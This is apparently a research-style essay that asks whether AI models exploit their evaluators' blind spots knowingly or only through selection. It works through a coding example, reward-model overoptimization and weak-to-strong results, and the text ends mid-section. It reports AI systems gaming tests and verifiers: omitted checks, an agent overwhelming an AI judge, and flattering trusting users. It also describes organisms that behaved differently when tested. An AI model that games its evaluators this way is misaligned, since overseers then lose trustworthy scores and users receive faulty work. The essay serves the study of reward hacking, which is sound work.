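# Does a trained AI model know its evaluator's blind spots, or did training merely select for them?

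## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers train AI models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models so that high-scoring outputs become more common, but the scoring is rarely perfect. Suppose a model writes short Python functions, and a program scores each function by running it on a few common inputs but never on an empty list. After training, the functions handle ordinary lists well, and nearly all the remaining bugs concern empty lists. Does the model know that empty lists go untested, or did training just remove the bugs that the tests could catch and leave the rest?

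Both answers fit the same list of bugs, but they predict different behavior on the model's next task. If training only removed the model's other bugs, the model will go on making the old mistake whoever is checking. If the model keeps track of what the tests cover, it may stop making that mistake when the coverage changes, and may start making a different one that the new tests miss.

### How a score changes a model

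A policy is the trained model seen as a rule that gives every possible output a probability for each input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The input is the room's temperature, the possible outputs are "heater on" and "heater off", and the thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It starts by switching at random and eventually learns a sensible rule that nobody wrote down. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a whole piece of text, here the code of a function.

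The evaluator is whatever scores the model during training. It can be a person, a test suite, another AI, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict judgments from people or other sources.

In one update of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several functions for the same request and the evaluator scores each. The training program subtracts a baseline, often the average score of the batch, from each score. It then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that functions scoring above the baseline become slightly more probable and functions scoring below it slightly less. Lambert gives the change as α(r − b)e, where α is a step size, r the score, b the baseline and e the direction in which moving the weights makes that output more probable.

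Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a function that averages a list. Two contain an arithmetic slip and fail the tests. Six pass, but five of those crash on an empty list and only one handles it properly. With one point for a pass, the baseline is 0.75, so the formula assigns −0.75 to each failure and +0.25 to each pass. Training reinforces the function that handles an empty list no more than each of the five that crash, because the formula has no term for anything the tests did not measure.

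### Blind spots

A blind spot is a class of outputs that the evaluator scores higher than they deserve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of an output minus its measured score, so the gap is negative in a blind spot. The survey attributes the gap to compression, meaning that a score reduces many qualities to one number, so outputs of very different merit can get the same score. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to overrate an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, AI judges pass on their own biases, and test suites check a result but not how the model reached it.

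Coding has many real counterparts to the empty list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied training with such a checker using MBPP, a public set of small Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and an extended version adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks, using only the original tests to assign reward, and then ran the additional tests on the rewarded programs. Of those programs, 2,821 failed. An audit of all the failures found that 47.57% of the programs were actually wrong; most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, disputed conventions or resource limits.

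Unlike random noise, these errors do not average out over training. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so training keeps rewarding the same kind of bug.

The empty-list bug is also milder than cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates ordinary false positives, which come from incomplete tests, from passes that a coding agent gets illegitimately, such as by looking up the published fix or editing the tests. The coding model here does nothing illegitimate. It writes code that looks like an honest attempt, so we can tell little from the bugs alone about what caused them.

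### When the evaluator knows less than the model

An engineer who notices the missing case can add an empty list to the tests. This kind of fix stops working once the model understands the work better than its evaluator does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a small-scale version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Despite the errors in the labels, the strong model usually outperformed the weak one. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that training only on weak labels that a separate predictor marks as trustworthy can match training on correct answers, and sometimes beat it. Still, the supervision in this setting can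 be "noisy, incomplete, or systematically wrong" (*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, 2026), and its systematic errors are blind spots.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a weaker model's labels to train strong students to prefer harmless answers, while also training them on a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. They then measured what share of the answers that the second objective had made wrong involved cases that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. In their first set of experiments, this share was around 0.2 or higher, sometimes above 0.5, and it grew with the difference in ability between the two models. Yang and colleagues called the pattern deception and suggested that the student can "explicitly perceive the knowledge boundary of the weak model".

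This pattern can arise even if the student knows nothing about the supervisor's blind spots. A weak supervisor's labels train the student strongly toward harmlessness where the supervisor is confident and right, weakly where it is unsure, and away from harmlessness where it is mistaken. A competing objective will therefore win most often where the supervisor is ignorant. When Yang and colleagues used only correct, confident labels, the effect persisted, and they inferred some deeper mechanism of perception. But dropping the uncertain examples also removes any training against the competing objective on similar examples, so the simpler account predicts persistence too. They also showed that, as students became stronger, the share of spoiled answers on questions that the student knew and the supervisor didn't grew faster than that set of questions. This is evidence against mistakes spread evenly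 over all questions, but not against mistakes that depend on the strength of the supervision. For students trained with no competing objective, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the effect of a larger share of wrong labels from more active deception.

### Four explanations for the same bugs

The coding model's bugs have at least four possible explanations, and only two of them involve what can properly be called knowledge about the tests.

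A model's accepted errors may match its evaluator's blind spots even if nothing in the model has changed. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. Suppose the program draws sixteen functions and discards those that fail the evaluator's tests. If the tests omit empty lists, the bugs in the remaining functions will mostly involve empty lists. Zhang similarly sampled three untrained base models and kept programs that passed the sparse tests but failed the fuller ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the filtered samples contained the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' accepted errors did. Zhang interpreted this as evidence that training at that scale (models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 training steps) selected errors the models already made.

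Training may instead have formed a habit, a learned tendency to produce certain outputs, with nothing inside the policy that represents the evaluator. The coding model divides by the length of the list without checking that it is above zero, because code written that way earned full marks thousands of times. A habit can look cunning, as in the example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) of a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests and never reasons about reward.

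An evaluator belief is an internal representation of what the evaluator checks or rewards that influences the policy's outputs. If the coding model represents the fact that its tests use only non-empty lists, but would write the same function without that representation, the representation is not an evaluator belief and does not explain the bugs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in the longer *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They count behavior that collects high reward as reward-seeking only if it is guided by beliefs about the grader, their word for the evaluator. They exclude a well-known game-playing agent that circled endlessly in a boat race, hitting targets for points, because it had no notion of a scoring process. They concede that the line is blurry because awareness of one's situation comes in degrees.

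In evaluator search, the policy compares candidate outputs by their predicted scores, either inside the network or in written reasoning, and chooses the best. The coding model might draft three versions of a function, predict that all three will pass, and submit the shortest, which happens to lack a check for empty lists. Such a search needs some way to predict scores, so it includes an evaluator belief, but a belief can also tip the model toward one way of writing without any comparison of alternatives.

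Højmark and colleagues note that the same model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason openly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Any answer therefore applies to a particular model doing a particular kind of task.

### Why training hides the difference

As long as no test contains an empty list, all four explanations produce functions that pass, so the evaluator has no basis for scoring them differently. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the general point. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern according to the behavior it causes. A pattern that pursues reward, a pattern that pursues long-term power but cooperates with training for now, and a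 collection of narrow habits can all produce the highest-scoring behavior. When all three do, training alone will not select between them.

The explanations lead to different predictions when something about the evaluator changes. The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction for the coding model, assuming no further training against the tests.

| Explanation | The real tests gain an empty-list case | The evaluator disappears | New documents describe tests that include empty lists, but the real tests stay the same |
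|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy, filtered from outside | Surviving functions improve at once; unfiltered output stays the same | Bugs of every kind return | No change |
| Habit | Same code, lower scores | Same code, same bugs | No change |
| Evaluator belief | Same code until the model learns of the new case, then checks for empty lists appear | Depends on what else guides the model | Checks for empty lists appear |
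| Evaluator search | As for a belief, and the model may also find new shortcuts that the tests still miss | Depends on whether the model still predicts a score, and on its other aims | Checks appear, and the code may adapt to other details in the description |

The last column separates habit from belief most sharply, because the only thing that changes is what the model has learned about its evaluator. Even there, a model that learns that testers care about empty lists may infer that users care too, and add the check for the users' sake. A surface cue can also trigger a habit. If training rewarded checks for empty lists whenever a prompt mentioned "edge cases", a description containing that phrase could bring the checks back without any belief about the tests.

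Removing the evaluator provides only limited evidence about whether a model knows its blind spots. Højmark and colleagues argue that when no grader is present, the approval a reward-seeking model was tracking is undefined and no longer guides its behavior. The model could become more careful or less. It may also wrongly believe it is still being graded and keep writing for tests that no longer exist.

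### Knowing the reward, knowing the error, and meaning to deceive

Showing that a model has an evaluator belief does not establish that it knows the evaluator's blind spots. The belief may only be about what the evaluator rewards, such as "The tests call this function on lists of one to ten numbers." Knowing a blind spot requires a belief about where the evaluator errs, such as "This function will crash on an empty list, the user would want it not to, and the tests won't detect it." To hold that belief, a model needs a standard of correctness, a prediction of the score, and an understanding of the difference between them. A model that predicted its test results perfectly but treated passing as all there is to being right would have an evaluator belief but no notion of a blind spot. A model could also know that crashing on an empty list is a bug without knowing what the tests contain.

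An experiment can easily show knowledge of reward without showing knowledge of error. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should return an even number and answers 4. It acts on a belief about the reward, but it could read both the reward and the conflict with the user's request in the prompt. The coding model would have to work out for itself that its tests omit a case that matters.

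Zhang has some exploratory evidence on how hard that is. Two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs they had written and tried to distinguish the correct ones from wrong ones that had passed the sparse tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, they scored 0.617 and 0.639. They scored 0.894 and 0.786 on the small trained model's errors, which came from a different pool of programs. Much of the weak signal on their own programs may come from recognizing which tasks tend to go wrong rather than which program is faulty. That would be coarse knowledge of where the tests fail, but enough to matter in some settings. The experiment measured what the models could detect when asked, not whether such knowledge shapes the code they write.

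To intend to deceive, a model must also have a particular aim. A model that knows about the missing test might leave out the check to keep its code short, include it anyway, or tell the user that the test is missing. Deception would mean leaving or hiding the bug so that someone forms a false belief about the code. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave motive out of their definition. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The motive still matters for how the model behaves later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, argues that a capable model with a coherent drive for reward would look for new ways to get it as they became available, while a patchwork of habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue new strategies competently.

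Someone investigating the coding model can take these questions in order of effort. The first step is to estimate a baseline, the number of empty-list bugs that selection alone would leave. The second is to determine whether a policy with no representation of the tests could produce this exploit at all. The third is to set a prior by estimating how readily this sort of training builds an internal search. The investigator needs all three before interpreting evidence from the model itself. The easiest way to get that evidence is to read the model's written reasoning and watch what it does around the tests. Changing its beliefs about the evaluator and comparing the code it then writes takes additional training runs. The hardest way is to look inside the network for a representation of the evaluator and alter it to see whether the code changes.

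## Working out what selection alone would produce

An investigator who finds that nearly all of the coding model's bugs involve empty lists needs to know how surprising that is. The natural comparison is a process that scores outputs and keeps the high-scoring ones, without any representation of the tests. If that process would leave the same bugs in the same proportions, the bugs are little evidence that the model knows anything about its evaluator.

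### Filtering out the visible bugs

Suppose that before training, 60% of the model's functions are correct, 25% contain a bug that the tests catch, and 15% fail only on empty lists, which the tests don't check. Empty-list bugs account for 15 of every 40 faulty functions, or 37.5%. A program then runs the tests and discards every function that fails them. Of each 100 functions, 75 remain, of which 60 are correct and 15 have the empty-list bug. So 80% of the remaining functions are correct, and the 20% that are faulty all have bugs in the tests' blind spot.

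The model has not changed, so the jump from 37.5% to 100% reflects only what the tests cover. The ratio of empty-list bugs to correct functions is more informative. It stays at one to four after the filter, because a pass-or-fail test treats the two alike. If the trained model wrote the empty-list bug in 45% of its functions, this filter could not explain that rate, and the investigator would have to look for something that favors the bug.

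Real tests also miss some bugs of the kind they are meant to catch. If they miss a tenth of the visible bugs, 2.5 more faulty functions out of every 100 pass, and the blind spot's share of the remaining errors drops to about 86%. So the investigator should measure the miss rate before deciding what share to expect.

A filter can produce this pattern while barely changing the distribution of the model's outputs. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the new distribution than the old one, and averages it over the new distribution's outputs. Here every surviving function becomes 1/0.75 times as probable, so the divergence is log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is very small compared with the experiments described below, which go up to about 10 nats.

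### Scores that favor the bug

Suppose the evaluator also gives higher scores to shorter code. Leaving out the check for an empty list saves a line or two, so functions with the hidden bug now score 1.0, correct functions 0.8, and functions with visible bugs 0.

Developers often train a model to raise its average score while penalizing divergence from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/temperature), where the temperature sets the strength of the penalty. At a temperature of 0.2, correct functions get a weight of 0.60 × exp(4), or about 32.8. Functions with visible bugs get 0.25 × exp(0), or 0.25, and those with empty-list bugs get 0.15 × exp(5), or about 22.3. Dividing by the total gives about 59% correct, under 1% with visible bugs and about 40% with empty-list bugs. The table gives rounded results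 for other temperatures.

| Temperature | Correct | Visible bug | Empty-list bug | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6% | 26% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 59% | under 1% | 40% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 35% | under 1% | 65% | 0.93 |

The average score rises from each row of the table to the next, but the share of correct functions rises and then falls. Light optimization mostly removes visible bugs. Once those are nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace correct functions with shorter, broken ones.

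Best-of-n sampling has an even stronger effect. It keeps an empty-list bug whenever at least one of the n functions has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or 48% for four draws and 93% for sixteen. With sixteen draws, an untrained model that writes the bug 15% of the time appears to exploit the evaluator almost every time.

So a high rate of hidden bugs doesn't show that the model knows its evaluator's blind spots either, unless the investigator has checked how the evaluator scores those bugs. To check this, the investigator needs to sample functions from the model as it was before training, sort them into the three groups by running fuller tests, and record the original evaluator's scores for each group. Zhang used the same logic for a pass-or-fail evaluator, comparing trained models' errors with filtered samples from untrained models.

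### Errors that come from picking the best

The evaluator in these examples has a consistent bias, but selection produces overrated outputs even when the evaluator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions based on uncertain estimates. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, because that option's estimate is likely to be too high.

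Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more when the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the truly best option's true value. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

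Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for options with identical true values and independent, normally distributed errors. With three options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten it is too high by 1.54. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007.

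Now let the sixteen functions differ in true quality. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average 1.25 of the winner's score is true quality and 1.25 is error in its favor. An evaluator that made no errors would have picked a function with a true quality of 1.77 on average.

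The model wrote all sixteen functions without regard to the scores, though someone who read only the winners might conclude that it had a talent for writing code that the evaluator overrates. The effect depends on the errors varying from one function to the next. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment, and if all sixteen functions shared the same overrated feature, choosing among them could not make that feature more common.

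Best-of-n selection also changes the distribution by a known amount. When no two outputs tie, the divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. This grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so increasing the number of draws from sixteen to a thousand raises the divergence only from 1.84 to 5.9 nats.

### Overoptimization without an adversary

The general name for these failures is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, only one of which needs an adversary.

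- **Regressional** failure is the optimizer's curse: selecting on a noisy measure also selects the noise.
- **Extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A judge that learned from ordinary code that concise functions tend to be better may go wrong when every function has been stripped to a single line.
- **Causal** failure comes from an intervention by whoever is using the measure. A team that deletes its failing tests will raise its pass rate without improving the code.
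- **Adversarial** failure requires another agent with different goals, such as one that acts in anticipation of how the measure will be used.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. If a model searched for code that its tests would wrongly accept, in order to serve some other aim, the failure would be adversarial. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms, so an adversary and a blind process can produce the same outputs. The categories classify failures by cause, which an investigator may not be able to infer from those outputs.

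The most widely used formal definition of reward hacking doesn't mention the policy's knowledge. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose 70% of one policy's functions are correct and the other 30% fail the tests, while 50% of a second policy's functions are correct and another 40% have an empty-list bug that the tests miss. The tests rank the second policy higher, by 90% to 70%, although it writes fewer correct functions. This makes the test score hackable, whether or not any policy knows why the rankings differ. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every randomized policy is allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

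How badly selection alone can go wrong depends on the distribution of the evaluator's errors. In the calculation with sixteen functions, more selection always improves true quality, but by less than it raises the scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only this weak effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest-scoring outputs can be mostly ones the evaluator overrated, and among those outputs, higher scores can be associated with lower quality.

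#### Measurements on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. They then scored the results with the large model. This "gold" score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model, and peaked at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on samples of up to a thousand answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d).

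They attributed the gradual loss captured by α to noise, and the eventual decline captured by β mainly to answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies. The models are old now, but their weakness makes the study a useful record of how much overoptimization happens without such strategies.

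They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same result, but that the two methods looked much more alike at equal scores from the small reward model. An investigator comparing the trained coding model with best-of-n samples should therefore match them by evaluator score rather than by divergence. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. If exploiting the reward model depended on understanding it, the larger policy might have exploited it more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

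Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Their theory treats each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution and lets the policy choose using comparisons between some of those draws. An answer that was never compared with another is no better than average in expectation, so the amount of comparison data limits how much selection can achieve. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 nats of additional divergence.

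They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for the exponential reweighting used in the table above, so a model of choosing among random draws predicts the benefits of optimization well. But both methods start from a fixed policy and reweight its outputs, so long reinforcement-learning runs might still teach a policy something beyond selection.

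### From choosing outputs to changing weights

Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the model that writes the outputs, and this affects which evaluator errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by working out which outputs gain probability under policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. In their simplest case, an output's logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability) changes at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

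To apply this rule to the coding model, we treat each of the three groups as a single output. The starting average score is 0.63. Correct functions score 0.17 above it and make up 60% of outputs, so their logit grows at a rate of 0.10. Empty-list bugs score 0.37 above the average but make up only 15% of outputs, so their logit grows at about 0.06. The logit for visible bugs falls at a rate of 0.16. At first, then, the logit for correct functions grows faster than the logit for empty-list bugs, even though empty-list bugs score higher.

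That changes as visible bugs disappear. When they are less than a quarter as common as empty-list bugs, the average score passes 0.8, and correct functions become worse than average. From then on, training makes correct functions less common, and only the empty-list bug becomes more common. The model discovers nothing in this calculation, since the scores never change and the bug is there from the start. But someone watching the run would see honest improvement followed by increasing exploitation, and might think the model had just discovered the evaluator's weakness.

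The same rule implies that many of the evaluator's errors do no harm. An output that the evaluator overrates but still scores below average will generally not become more probable. An output that the model almost never produces will generally not become more probable within a limited amount of training either, because its small probability slows its own growth. Shang and colleagues proved this even for idealized training in which every possible output contributes to each update. Real training uses samples, so an exploit that the model writes once in ten thousand attempts would appear about ten times in 100,000 samples. An exploit that the original model practically never writes but the trained model writes constantly is harder to explain by simple selection, and raises the question of what information about the evaluator could have reached the weights.

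Some of the evaluator's errors even help training. If the model is much more likely to write a mediocre answer than an excellent one, and the mediocre answer is scored fairly, the model can end up giving that answer most of the probability and stop improving. Scoring the mediocre answer too low steers training towards the excellent one. So an investigator cannot predict exploitation from a list of the evaluator's mistakes alone, because the original model's probabilities matter just as much.

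#### Weak verifiers in practice

Several recent training runs show the pattern of improvement followed by exploitation. In rubric-based training, an AI verifier checks an answer against a written list of criteria and gives credit for each one it judges to be met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training verifier's judgments with those of three stronger AI judges on medical and scientific questions. Weak verifiers produced large gains in training reward that the stronger judges did not confirm.

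*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that early in the medical runs with a weak verifier, about 39% of the criteria for which answers newly gained credit were not met. By the end of training, that figure had risen by about 25 percentage points. Selection alone would produce such a rise, because as genuine improvements run out, a larger share of new credit has to come from the verifier's mistakes. The rise was also about the same for policies of three sizes, as in Gao and colleagues' earlier comparison. Better knowledge of the verifier in larger models could make the rise differ with size, so the similarity is modest evidence for selection.

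The kinds of mistakes fit this account too. Answers often gained credit by meeting one half of a two-part criterion, by only implying something the rubric required them to state, or by discussing a related topic. A model makes such near misses even when it is trying to answer properly. Because the verifier accepts them, training makes them more common.

A stronger verifier reduced this kind of exploitation but could not fix gaps in the rubric. When the rubric omitted important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A model could come to write such answers by learning that covering more points earns credit, without learning that the rubric omitted accuracy.

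Other exploits look more deliberate. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the AI judge, which then accepted wrong results. A person who did this would probably be doing it on purpose, but ordinary reinforcement could have increased the complexity step by step if slightly more complex strings were slightly more likely to confuse the judge. To tell whether the exploit was deliberate or developed this way, an investigator would want early samples from the run, to see whether simpler strings appeared first and already raised the reward.

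A late start is not strong evidence of insight either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, the reward from one small AI verifier tracked GPT-4o's judgments for about 450 training iterations and then diverged sharply. As the coding example shows, a fixed bias can have little effect until the easier gains are gone. Such explanations would be easier to check if the verifier's biases were known in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed where researchers insert chosen biases into a verifier and track how training comes to exploit them.

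### Elaborate exploits from blind search

Selection can produce very elaborate exploits, as digital evolution has shown, though investigators may attribute these to selection less readily than near misses or missing checks. In digital evolution experiments, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps those that score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved.

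GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, was working on a sorting program whose tests checked whether its output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and that candidate and its peers then received perfect scores. When researchers limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

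Another case closely resembles a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. When Ofria randomized the inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test by chance and reproduced quickly afterwards.

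Ofria's organisms responded to a feature of the test, so in a limited sense they contained information about it. But they could not have had a concept of being tested, and nothing in the process planned ahead. Organisms with a mutation that happened to stop reproduction on the test inputs survived and passed it to their descendants. In this report's terms, that is a habit triggered by a cue. Behavior that differs between testing and normal use therefore doesn't show that a system understands what a test is.

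These cases show that blind selection can produce such exploits, but they don't show that it produced any particular one in a language model. Random mutations carry no knowledge of software testing, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and ways to cheat them before its training against an evaluator begins. The same exploit therefore has more possible explanations in a language model. Evolution also tries enormous numbers of candidates, so an investigator should ask whether the training run was long enough, and its samples varied enough, for a similar process to find the exploit by chance.

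### The weak-to-strong results against the baseline

Yang and colleagues' experiments with weak supervisors are a good test of the baseline, because Yang and colleagues interpreted errors concentrated in the supervisor's blind spots as deception. They describe one setup in enough detail to work out what would happen without deception.

In this setup, a weak teacher gives the probability w that the harmless answer in a pair is better, and the student learns to give its own probability m. The ordinary training loss is lowest when m equals w. To create a conflict, Yang and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the student further towards the harmful answer whenever m is below 0.5. At the strength they used in their main experiments, the loss with the penalty is lowest at m = w/1.5.

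That value is below 0.5 only if w, the teacher's confidence, is below 0.75, so the penalty can keep an answer wrong only in that range. When w is 0.7, the student can settle at 0.47, which counts as a wrong answer. When w is 0.8, the lowest point is 0.53, so training moves the student back to the right answer. Yang and colleagues also used 0.75 as their cutoff for what the teacher "knows". A student that fitted its training examples perfectly would therefore make all of these lasting mistakes on questions the teacher "doesn't know", simply because of how the loss is built.

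They measured the mistakes on separate test questions, so the match need not be exact. They also found the pattern in experiments that trained the student only on which answer the teacher preferred. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to those experiments, but another part of the baseline does. A wrong preference means the teacher's confidence in the right answer was below 0.5, so here too every wrong label is on a question the teacher doesn't know. A student that generalizes from those labels will tend to make mistakes on similar questions.

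The baseline also accounts for the disproportionate rise, among stronger students, in the share of spoiled answers on questions that only the student knew. Suppose the teacher doesn't know the answers to half of all questions, and the second objective spoils answers only in that half, at random. If the student knows 30% of that half, then 30% of the spoiled answers will be on questions it knew, although questions that only the student knows make up just 15% of the total. If a stronger student knows 60% of that half, these shares are 60% and 30%. The first share rises by 30 percentage points and the second by 15, which doesn't require the stronger student to be more deceptive.

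Another problem with reading these results as evidence of knowledge is that Yang and colleagues judged what the student knew by testing a separate copy of the model, trained on correct labels. They counted a question as known if that copy was confident and right. The student that made the mistake had learned from the weak teacher's labels, and may never have been confident of the right answer.

The students may still have had some representation of their teachers' limits. A more informative experiment would shuffle the teacher's confidence values among the questions before training. If the students' mistakes then followed the shuffled values instead of what the teacher actually didn't know, the strength of the supervision would explain them.

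### Optimizers that can reason

So far, a simple process has done the selecting, whether a filter, an update rule or a round of mutations. But some optimizers are themselves language models. In prompt optimization, one language model reads examples of a second model's outputs and their scores, then rewrites the second model's instructions to raise the scores. The second model's weights stay fixed.

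Such an optimizer, applied to the coding model, might find that functions without a check for empty lists get higher scores. It could then add an instruction such as "Never write special handling for empty lists; it lowers the score." Hidden bugs would increase, and this time part of the system would have identified what the evaluator rewards. But that knowledge would be in the optimizer and its written instructions. The coding model would only be following the instructions, and without them it would go back to writing the bug 15% of the time.

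The wording of the instruction also affects what the coding model can be said to believe. "Keep functions as short as possible" produces the bug without mentioning an evaluator, while "The tests never use empty lists" gives the model a belief about the evaluator that it can use for other purposes in the same conversation. An investigator should therefore read the full prompt before searching the weights for an explanation.

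Because the optimizer has to write its strategy into the prompt, the exploit is often easy to read. In experiments with three deliberately flawed reward functions, prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually described the strategy openly. The strategy appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the same flaws at similar rates. In one experiment, the reward was higher for agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of trusting users and correcting those of skeptical users. The optimized prompt included instructions for telling these users apart and responding to each kind. Deleting the exploitative instructions generally reduced the exploitation.

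The method can miss exploits, however. If the model already exploits the evaluator without being told to, the optimized prompt doesn't need to describe the strategy. The coding model's original 15% of empty-list bugs could persist this way. Deleting the obvious instructions sometimes left other wording that indirectly caused the same behavior. In two of the three experiments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some of what the model learned in training may have been hard to put into words.

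Developers who combine evolution with language models already plan for optimizers that exploit what they can read. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Google Cloud's user guide *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the system may find inputs that produce artificially high scores, and advises keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see. Hiding the code would not stop random mutation from exploiting the evaluator, because mutation never reads the code. A language model can still learn about the evaluator from the scores, but it can no longer find a missing test case just by reading the file.

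## Deciding whether the exploit requires a model of the evaluator

Hiding AlphaEvolve's scoring code removes one way a language model could learn about its evaluator. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, the coding model can come to leave out the check for empty lists without ever seeing the tests, because its scores depend on what the tests omit. To decide whether this exploit requires a model of the evaluator, an investigator can trace how the tests affect the weights and examine what information from the tests ends up there and in what form.

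### What a score carries into the weights

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that REINFORCE, the update rule described earlier, credits each step of an output with the reward still to come. A language model writes a function one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the tests score only the finished function. Without discounting, every token therefore gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the line that divides by the list's length or to a variable name.

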